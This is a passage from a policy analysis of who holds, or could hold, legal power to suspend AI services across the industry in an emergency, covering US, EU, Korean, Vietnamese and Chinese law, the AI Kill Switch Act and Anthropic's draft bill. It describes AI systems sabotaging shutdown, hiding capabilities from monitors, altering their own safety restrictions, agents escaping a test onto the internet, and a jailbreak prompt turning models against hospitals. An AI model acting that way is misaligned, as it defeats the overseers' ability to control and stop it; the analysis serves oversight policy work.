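An export-control order would restrict only foreigners. A company that could check its users' nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June, might obey a similar order and still serve every citizen and permanent resident, including criminals. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, has already advised American companies to know which of their employees could keep using a restricted model (Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*). As companies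 prepare in this way, export control becomes less useful in an emergency that starts at home. It also does little about open-weight models, because the rules exempt software that its makers have already published widely.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the government held back an OpenAI model without issuing an order. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it offered only a preview to a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

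The request relied on voluntary testing agreements. Perez traces these to memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with a government institute in August 2024; Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined similar arrangements by May 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

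The delay affected only a release, but officials could just as easily phone five companies and ask them to cut services. Companies that had watched Anthropic lose two models might well agree. A person familiar with the June order told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House", and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". This kind of pressure is fast and could reach the whole industry. But a determined company can refuse, and an official's informal request does not protect competitors who act on it together, as the oil companies learned in *Socony-Vacuum*.

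### What Executive Order 14409 does and declines to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order directs agencies to strengthen government networks, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Its section on frontier models gives officials 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".

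Developers may volunteer such a model for government review for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order does not create a power to suspend a model already in service, but it does not remove any such power either, because a later section preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Commerce could therefore use export law against Anthropic without contradicting the order's text, although the letter fitted poorly with the order's voluntary approach. According to an article in Just Security, the president could not have created compulsory licensing by executive order without a supporting statute.

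A developer may decline to take part in the framework, an obvious gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified. Officials settled the framework's details with leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and apparently leaves out open-weight ones. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers. None of the reported details concern a joint cut in services.

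### Three older American emergency powers

A president who wants to cut services across the industry needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. When President Truman tried to prevent a wartime strike by seizing the country's steel mills, the Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) because no statute allowed it. Three statutes are the most likely sources of that authority for AI, but using any of them to cut AI services is untested.

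**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act**, passed in 1977, is the main legal basis for American economic sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. His order can bind everyone under US jurisdiction, so he could use a single order to make all American AI companies stop serving a list of countries or people. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard essay.

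The Act is a poor fit for a general cut because it deals with foreign threats and foreign property. If hackers in another country were using American models to attack hospitals, the president could declare an emergency and bar dealings with them. But if a model escaped from a laboratory in California, the threat would come from inside the country. An ordinary American's subscription to an American chatbot involves no obvious foreign property. Government lawyers could argue that foreign shareholders or customers give foreigners an interest in the service, but by that reasoning the Act would cover nearly every large company in the country.

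Congress also excluded personal communications and "informational materials", such as books and films, from the Act. In 2020 two federal judges relied on these exceptions when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are informational materials, and the company that sued over the June order has already made a similar argument. In February 2026 the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, holding that the power to regulate imports did not include a power to impose tariffs.

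**The Defense Production Act** fits domestic services better. Section 101 lets the president require companies to put contracts needed for national defence ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for that purpose. Section 101 lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, unlike section 708, which covers voluntary agreements. Presidents have delegated most of the power over industrial goods and services to the Commerce Secretary. The Act defines national defence so broadly that the government would not need a war to use section 101.

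The priority power would give hospitals or network defenders first access to AI, and would reduce other people's service only as a side effect. If Commerce ordered every provider to reserve 30% of its inference capacity for such users, a provider running at full capacity would have to throttle everyone else by 30%, but a provider with 30% of its chips idle could comply without slowing anyone's service.

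The allocation power comes closer to authorizing a deliberate cut. Commerce's regulations allow the department to order a company to stop or reduce production, to forbid particular uses of a service, or to cap how much of a service goes to a given use. On paper, the department could limit every provider's agents to a tenth of their normal tokens. A single order could also cover the whole industry. In April 2020 FEMA used the allocation power to bar all exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval.

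In that case, the agency restricted exports because American hospitals were short of masks. Congress designed allocation for shortages, and before controlling the general civilian market in a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. But during a wave of AI-driven attacks, the government would be acting because criminals had too much AI. It could argue, perhaps correctly, that defenders needed the capacity, but a court could treat that as a pretext if the chips then stood idle. An allocation order therefore looks defensible for moving capacity to essential users but doubtful for a full suspension.

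A company that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of only $10,000, although responsible individuals can go to prison for up to a year. The Act also protects companies from damages claims for what they do to comply, which may matter more than the fine to a provider with thousands of service contracts.

**Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934** has the widest reach on paper. If the president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States, he may close any or all facilities for wire communication, or have the government take them over. He may do the same with radio stations in a wider range of national emergencies. President Franklin Roosevelt used the section in December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, to give a government board control over radio.

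AI services reach users mostly through cables, so the stricter war condition would probably apply. Attacks by a hostile state might meet it, but a crime wave or an escaped model would not. It is also unclear whether a data centre that computes answers is a facility for wire communication. The definition includes equipment and services incidental to transmission, which clearly covers the centre's network connections but may not cover its chips. The president might close the connections instead, but in a shared data centre this would also disconnect other tenants' systems, perhaps including a hospital's records. Using powers over the electricity supply would cause similar disruption to other users.

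None of the three statutes was written to let the government suspend a domestic AI service because the service itself is dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act would create that power, but Congress has not passed it. The California and New York laws that require companies to report serious incidents do not let officials stop a model either.

### The European Union

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers both models sold through an API and models published for download.

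The Commission may act where "necessary and appropriate", a standard loose enough to cover an emergency. Its procedure is less suited to one, because providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The Commission can shorten or skip this step if the matter is urgent, but it only gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and has no experience of using them overnight. The article also applies to providers individually. Officials could send the same request to all of them on one day, but would need to justify each request, including those to companies whose models had caused no trouble. Users outside the EU would keep their service.

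The Act's better-known stop button is much less useful for a cut. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids, to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The button is for the person who oversees the system at the organisation using it. Perez points out that no public authority may press it or order someone else to. Also, a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. National authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market, but they may give its operator up to fifteen working days to act.

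Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models have promised to restrict or withdraw a model themselves if they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. Each company judges only its own models, so one company's finding that a risk is unacceptable does not oblige another to act.

### Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has a power closer to an emergency brake. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask developers, providers and users of intelligent information services to activate an emergency shutdown if this is needed to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Those asked must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. The power would cover attacks on hospitals but not attacks that only emptied bank accounts.

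Nothing in Perez's account of the article limits a request to one company, so an agency could plausibly address every provider in the country. But dozens of agencies hold this power, so two could send conflicting requests, and none is responsible for preparing to use it. The science minister may recommend that companies build a shutdown function but cannot require it under this article. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not fix these problems. It lets the minister order a company to stop breaking its safety duties, but only after finding a violation. That is too slow for an attack in progress, and the minister could not use it against a company that had broken no rule.

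Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a temporary suspension without waiting for the company to fail in these duties. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibility among the national laws studied.

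The Vietnamese power applies to the system that had the incident, so it is harder to use against a rival's system that might have the same flaw but has not yet caused harm. Under a transitional rule, the authorities may also seek a suspension of systems that were already running when the law took effect if they pose a risk of serious harm, even without an incident. This rule lasts for twelve months from that date, or eighteen for systems in healthcare, education and finance.

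### China

China's rules give regulators several ways to suspend a service, although they were written mainly to control information. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it. If the provider refuses to correct a problem, or the circumstances are serious, regulators may order it to suspend the service. Rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect in July 2026. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop the service, which resembles an automatic cut, and to keep the records.

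These powers apply to one provider at a time. China's Cybersecurity Law contains a broader power, which allows temporary restrictions on network communications in specified areas during a major public security incident if the State Council, China's cabinet, decides on or approves them. Such an order could cut off every AI service in a province at once, along with anything else that used the affected networks.

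China has also done more than most countries to plan for AI emergencies. Its emergency response law divides the work into prevention, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. In September 2025, the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued guidelines that apply this sequence to generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The guidelines help each provider prepare, but Zhang and colleagues judge that China's AI rules mainly address content and security problems, not catastrophes.

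In practice, Chinese regulators may not need a single order. The blocks on exam questions showed that they can get competing companies to restrict a function during the same few hours. This ability depends on their influence over companies whose services need their approval, and it is the one advantage that no other government discussed here can match. It would not extend to the leading American companies.

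### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez searched forty AI governance instruments for binding requirements to stop a system or service, or to make stopping it possible. The instruments include laws, international codes, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain such a requirement: the EU's AI Act, Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's AI law, China's 2023 and 2026 measures, and California's AI Transparency Act. Three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation.

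Not all seven would help with an industry-wide cut. California's law, which has nothing to do with emergencies, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-made content. But the count also excludes general laws that apply to AI, such as the export controls that removed two frontier models from users around the world. Perez does not claim that the list is complete. None of the forty instruments fully explains how several actors should coordinate a stop.

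The table compares the main powers, including the general American laws that Perez's count leaves out. The American penalties are the statutory maximums, before any adjustment for inflation.

| Authority | Trigger | Target | Penalty for refusing | Could one order reach every provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US export controls** (Commerce) | A risk to national security from an export | Foreigners' access to a model | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison; civil fines of $300,000 or twice the transaction | Yes, by a general rule, or by identical letters. Contested, and Americans could keep access |
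| **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** (president) | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Dealings that involve a foreign interest | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison; civil fines of $250,000 or twice the transaction | Yes, for foreign dealings. Doubtful for domestic service; untested |
| **Defense Production Act**, section 101 (president, mostly through Commerce) | A national defence need, plus a finding of scarcity for general civilian controls | Materials, services and facilities | Up to $10,000 and one year in prison | Yes, to reserve or redirect capacity. Doubtful for a suspension; untested |
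| **Communications Act**, section 706 (president) | A proclaimed war or threat of war, for wire facilities | Communication facilities | Up to $5,000 for a company and one year in prison for a person; more for intent to harm the US | Yes, on paper, if data centres or their connections count; untested |
| **EU AI Act**, Article 93 (European Commission) | Where necessary and appropriate | A general-purpose model on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only by parallel requests, each with its own reasons |
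| **Korea**, Article 60 (any central agency head) | Imminent harm to life or body | Developers, providers and users of intelligent services | Perez identifies none | Plausibly, but no agency is in charge |
| **Vietnam**, Article 12 (state agencies) | A serious incident | The AI system concerned | Perez identifies none | Probably not, unless every system is involved |
| **China**, 2023 Interim Measures (regulators) | Refusal to correct a problem, or serious circumstances | A public generative AI service | Suspension is itself the sanction | By parallel orders; the Cybersecurity Law could reach all services in one area |

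## Who should hold the power to order a cut

None of the existing powers clearly puts one official in charge of cutting AI services across the whole industry. Since 2024, American lawmakers, companies and scholars have proposed new ones, but they disagree about whether the decision belongs to a cabinet secretary, a judge or the company that runs the model. Whoever holds the power must be able to use it within hours and understand what they are switching off. The public must also be able to trust them not to use it against political opponents or business rivals.

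### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed proposal for services already in use. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a system restricted or shut down, acting through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks.

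Read literally, the bill's thresholds of $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue exclude a new model for the rest of the year in which it is released, because the revenue must come from the previous calendar year. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary could avoid this by treating all versions of Claude as one technology, or by rewriting the definitions, which the bill requires the Secretary to update within 90 days and then every year.

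Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, acknowledged that it would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He explained that the government cannot fix such a model by working with the company.

The Secretary may give an order only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
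- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

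Only the item on unintended conduct sets a minimum amount of harm. A coding assistant that hid one failed command from a monitor would technically qualify under another item, so a Secretary who wanted a reason to act against a company could probably find one. The main protection is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order may tell the company to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, or shut the system down. Every covered company would have to be able to do all four. The bill also mentions gentler steps, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version, but the Secretary only has to consider requiring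 companies to prepare them. If the rules left these steps out, the Secretary could order a company to throttle its service when it had no tested way to do so.

The company would carry out the order itself. The department would get no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as it could, and confirm to the Secretary that it had obeyed. The department would then verify compliance, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

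A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it files within 60 days.

The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations in general and up to $20 million a day for violations of its emergency provisions. A $20 million fine is about two weeks' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but less than four hours' revenue for one that takes in $50 billion, so the fine alone might not persuade the largest companies to obey. The attorney general could also ask a court to order them to comply. But the bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose off switch failed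 during an emergency might owe nothing.

### Changing the bill for an industry-wide cut

The bill lets the Secretary give orders to "the covered entity at issue", which means the company whose system had the incident. This wording would cause delay in an emergency that involves several companies. In an invented example, criminals find a prompt that makes AI models attack hospital computers, and from 8:00 on Monday they do $10 million of damage an hour. If they use one company's model, the damage reaches $100 million at 18:00, and the Secretary may then order that company to stop. If they spread the attacks evenly across three companies' models, the damage from each model doesn't reach $100 million until 14:00 on Tuesday, when the total is already $300 million. Even then, a fourth company whose model has the same weakness but has done no damage could keep running it.

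The Secretary might try to act sooner by arguing that a model tricked into attacking hospitals is pursuing a goal its developer never intended. If a court accepted that argument, the attack would count as loss of control regardless of how much damage it had done.

The table lists the changes that would turn the bill into a power over the whole industry.

| What the bill provides | Problem in an industry-wide emergency | Possible change |
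|---|---|---|
| An order to the company "at issue" | Rivals with the same weakness keep running | Let one order cover every company whose model may have the weakness |
| An incident must have occurred | The damage comes before the order | Accept strong evidence that serious harm is imminent |
| No incidents in structured testing | Models that escape from a test may fall outside the law | Include any test that affects outside systems |
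| A $500 million revenue test | New models and some cloud sellers may fall outside the law | Cover every seller of a frontier model, and compute providers |
| No expiry date or resumption conditions | Companies that did no harm could stay closed indefinitely | Set a short time limit and state what would end the cut |

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the trouble over Fable 5, but the bill might not have covered either. The department could argue that OpenAI's agents had left their test once they reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill does not define "other structured testing", though, so the break-in might still count as testing. The Fable 5 jailbreak also came out of testing and had caused no known harm.

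Extending an order to companies that have had no incident would also make the order easier to challenge. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. As Perez recounts, a court blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt. An official who suspends five companies because of one company's incident should expect the same objection, and would need evidence that the other four models share the weakness or that nobody can yet tell which model is responsible.

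### Supporters and prospects

The bill's supporters want it for different reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that a reliable way to shut agents down will help American companies sell them faster, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, calls the bill a first step and wants more done about the risk of human extinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute also support it. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted companies to have a guaranteed ability to shut their systems down, which is not quite the same as wanting the government to decide when companies use it.

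When the bill appeared, Semafor raised the practical objection that capable models may resist being switched off. That affects how engineers should build the switch, but it doesn't settle who should operate it.

The political obstacles are larger. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill, which is still in committee, before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax, would still have to sign it. Lieu's next bill, still in draft, deals with testing, auditing and disclosure.

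The other main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. The Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, but the power applies to one company at a time and, as WLRN describes it, only to development. The bill would also create a senior AI security official in the Commerce Department, who could license independent organisations to assess the companies. This would give the official who orders a stop a better source of technical advice than the Kill Switch Act does.

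### California's attempt to leave the switch with developers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build a shutdown capability but let them decide when to use it. Developers of covered models would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every copy or variant they controlled. The duty would have covered both development and services, but applied to each company separately. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to intervene if a company broke the law.

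OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. After the legislature amended it, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

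SB 1047 would also have required some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer used for a powerful model. This provision attracted less attention, but it would have helped in an industry-wide cut because a few operators serve many developers.

### Anthropic's proposal to make the government go to court

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

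An independent evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department would then have to prove its case in federal court. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. If the evaluator in the hospital example took the full 72 hours to report, the criminals would do $720 million of damage before the government began preparing its case.

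The procedure would apply to one developer's model at a time, but it would cover development and internal use as well as public services. A court could therefore have stopped OpenAI's agents inside the company if someone had recognised the danger in time.

Sources differ on how much of its existing power the government would keep. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that the draft would bar other agencies and officials from suspending a model themselves. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the court procedure would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the administration could avoid the court by sending another letter like the one it sent in June 2026.

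Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety advocacy group, objected that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it running. He also thought the draft would take away state courts' existing power to suspend dangerous models. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said the draft did too little to protect the public. David Sacks, by contrast, argued that it would treat too many companies as frontier developers and hurt start-ups.

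Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, preferred the FRONTIER Act but gave the best defence of the draft. He thought it might make sense to weaken emergency shutdown powers if you didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Bullock in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, but argues that Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic may have had both motives. Within a few months it had fought the Pentagon and lost two models for weeks, so it had good reason to want a judge involved, but it also had an obvious commercial interest in being hard to stop.

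Cimino compared the procedure to the one for imminent dangers at work, under which a US safety inspector cannot close the plant and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a court can grant such an order temporarily without hearing the employer first, and that a frontier model should be shut down before the matter is argued. Perez describes a useful compromise in the Clean Air Act, which lets the environmental regulator issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if there is no time to go to court.

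Anthropic has promised to revise the draft. Cimino also said the company would explore how the government could adjust the pace of frontier development across the industry when the risks warranted it. That power would not cover services.

### Orders to compute providers

Perez proposes emergency legislation to let the agency that oversees AI order companies to interrupt specified activity by agents. The orders could go to compute providers, companies that host models, and the gateways that carry agents' requests to other services. The agency could issue them only to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would identify the activity, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. The proposal covers services and agents in use, not development.

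The main attraction of ordering cloud companies to make the cut is how many systems it could affect. An order to three large companies could stop agents built on a dozen models, including open-weight models that run on rented machines and that their developers can no longer control. It might also reach a stolen model if the thief rents computing power. Perez points out that no current law addresses this part of the system.

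Compute providers may not know what their customers are doing. A cloud company can see that a customer is using 500 chips, but it may be unable to tell whether the chips are running a hospital's scheduling agent or an attack. If the agency cannot identify the activity precisely, the provider must either leave some attackers connected or disconnect innocent customers. An order limited to cloud companies would also miss developers that run models in their own data centres.

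Perez would therefore require everyone needed to stop an agent to agree on a plan before the agent goes into use. Providers would also have to check that a stop command is genuine. This is a scholar's proposal that no bill has yet included, though SB 1047's rule for computing clusters came closest.

### Who grounded the aircraft

Aviation regulators have twice this century made the kind of decision that an AI emergency might require. On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared US airspace within hours. At about 9:25 a.m., after two hijacked airliners had hit the World Trade Center, the FAA's command centre stopped all take-offs. At 9:42 the centre learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft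 safely, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks.

On September 11, 2001, Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, ordered all civilian aircraft over the United States to land. He did not know how many planes had been hijacked or which ones, and one of them, United Airlines Flight 93, was still in the air. Almost all the other aircraft were harmless, but he could not identify the hijacked ones in time, and landing every plane was much less dangerous than leaving a hijacked one in the air. His order is the closest precedent for cutting every company's service when nobody knows which model is responsible. But Sliney had an advantage that no AI official has, because the FAA's controllers were already in contact with most of the planes and had the authority to direct them.

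The decision to ground the Boeing 737 MAX took longer and covered only one type of aircraft. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China grounded the type on 11 March, and the European regulator and others followed on 12 March. That day the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding. It changed its position on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes. President Trump announced the grounding.

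The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before investigators had found the cause of the crashes, but it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so. It knew the aircraft well, partly because it had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. That closeness also gave critics reason to doubt its independence. The first regulators to ground the aircraft had fewer ties to Boeing and no more proof than the FAA had.

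The two cases support giving the power to a specialist agency whose staff are allowed to act on incomplete evidence. They also show that an agency can use this power within minutes when the danger is obvious, yet hesitate for days when acting would mean admitting that its earlier approval was wrong. An AI agency that had tested and cleared a model would face the same temptation to wait.

### The candidates within one country

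**The companies** can act in minutes, and they know their own models best. But the developer designs the tests and interprets the results while having the most to lose from a stop, a problem Perez calls the epistemic conundrum of AI. In July 2026 OpenAI had the relevant logs and still misjudged what its agents were doing. A company can also cut only its own service, and many people would object to a handful of executives deciding for everyone. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who wrote in September, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence".

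Companies should still have a duty to stop their own models, and the engineer on shift should be able to stop them. California adopted a rule like this for oil refineries after a fire at Chevron's Richmond plant in 2012. Under that rule, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A similar rule at AI companies would let an engineer stop a model during an attack without first waking an executive.

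**An industry body or shared auditor** could warn every vulnerable company within about an hour and would keep politicians out of the decision. But its independence would be hard to establish. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible evaluator, and Olson reports that sceptics point to financial and personal ties between the two. An industry body would also renew the accusation that the leading companies want a cartel. An auditor could enforce its decisions only through contracts, so a company that had never signed one could ignore it.

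**A specialist agency** could employ people who test frontier models all year, practise emergency orders with every company, and answer to the public for the results. The United States has no specialist agency with the power to stop an AI service. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements, and Perez judges that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models. A new agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and it might hire so many of their former employees that it adopted the companies' view of the industry's problems.

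**A security department** is better prepared for an attack in progress. Homeland Security already has intelligence, emergency staff, and contacts with the hospitals, banks and power companies that both the attack and the cut would affect. But CISA's expertise is mainly in networks, and it would probably need help judging whether four companies' models share a flaw. It might also rely on classified evidence that the companies could not rebut.

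**The head of government** has an election mandate, can direct every department at once, and can call foreign leaders. If a cut will disrupt millions of people's work, there is a good democratic argument for making an elected leader responsible for it. But giving the power to the head of government also carries the greatest danger of political misuse. A president could cut off a popular source of information before an election, or shut down the services of a company that had criticised the government, and the threat alone might be enough to make companies obedient.

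Recent events give this fear some basis. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Judge Rita Lin granted the company an injunction. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that she wrote that nothing in the law supported branding an American company a potential saboteur "for expressing disagreement with the government". A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax could also refuse to act in a real emergency.

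If Homeland Security held the power, the president could still control its use, because the president can dismiss the Secretary at any time. Congress could create a new agency and give its head a fixed term, but in recent years the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's ability to protect such officials from dismissal.

**A court** is the most independent candidate, as the Pentagon case shows. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours if the government has its evidence ready. But judges have no staff who monitor models, so they depend on someone else to notice the danger and explain it. Perez concludes that courts and agencies are least equipped to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. A court order also normally binds only the parties to the case. By October 2026, eight states had asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced AI models until it had adequate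 safeguards, according to Mowshowitz. Even if they win, the order will cover only OpenAI's development work, not its rivals'.

### An international off switch

A cut ordered by the US or Chinese government would leave the other country's services running. Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. It would cover every company in the participating countries and rely heavily on monitoring and controlling specialised chips.

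Barnett and Scher want the switch mainly so that the world can later impose a long halt on frontier AI, which might last for decades. They argue that people who doubt the danger of extinction should still want the ability to halt, because it would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. The same monitoring could support a cut that lasted only a few days. They acknowledge that the system would be difficult to set up, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy. They also see a moderate risk that it would lock in a bad political order, which is a serious concern about any body able to switch off AI worldwide.

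Without an agreement, countries that fear a rival's AI could threaten to sabotage it, which might slow development but would carry a high risk of war. A switch that countries agree on looks much better. But the United States and China seem unlikely to let an international official suspend their leading companies within hours. Each would probably demand a veto, and a body with vetoes could easily fail to act in time.

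National regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of each other without an order from any international body. Governments could adopt a similar, more modest arrangement for AI services, keeping their own powers but agreeing in advance to share warnings and evidence. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could carry such warnings between them.

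Britain hopes to negotiate a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026 and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The planned subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. They do not include a shared power to halt services, although rules on disclosing incidents would help governments decide when to use their own powers. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but the United States has been pushing for lighter regulation. By September it had secured a G20 agreement on light-touch AI regulation, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

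### Weighing the candidates

The ratings in the table assume that a law or treaty has given each candidate the power to order a cut and that the candidate has prepared to use it.

| Candidate | Speed | Technical knowledge | Independence | Legal legitimacy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Minutes | Best on their own models | Low | Clear for their own services | Their own customers |
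| **Industry body or auditor** | About an hour | Good, with full access | Depends on who pays and staffs it | Rests on contracts | Companies that have signed |
| **Specialist agency** | Minutes to days | Good, if it can hire | Moderate | High | Every company under national law |
| **Security department** | Hours | Strong on attacks, weaker on models | Low to moderate | High | Every company under national law |
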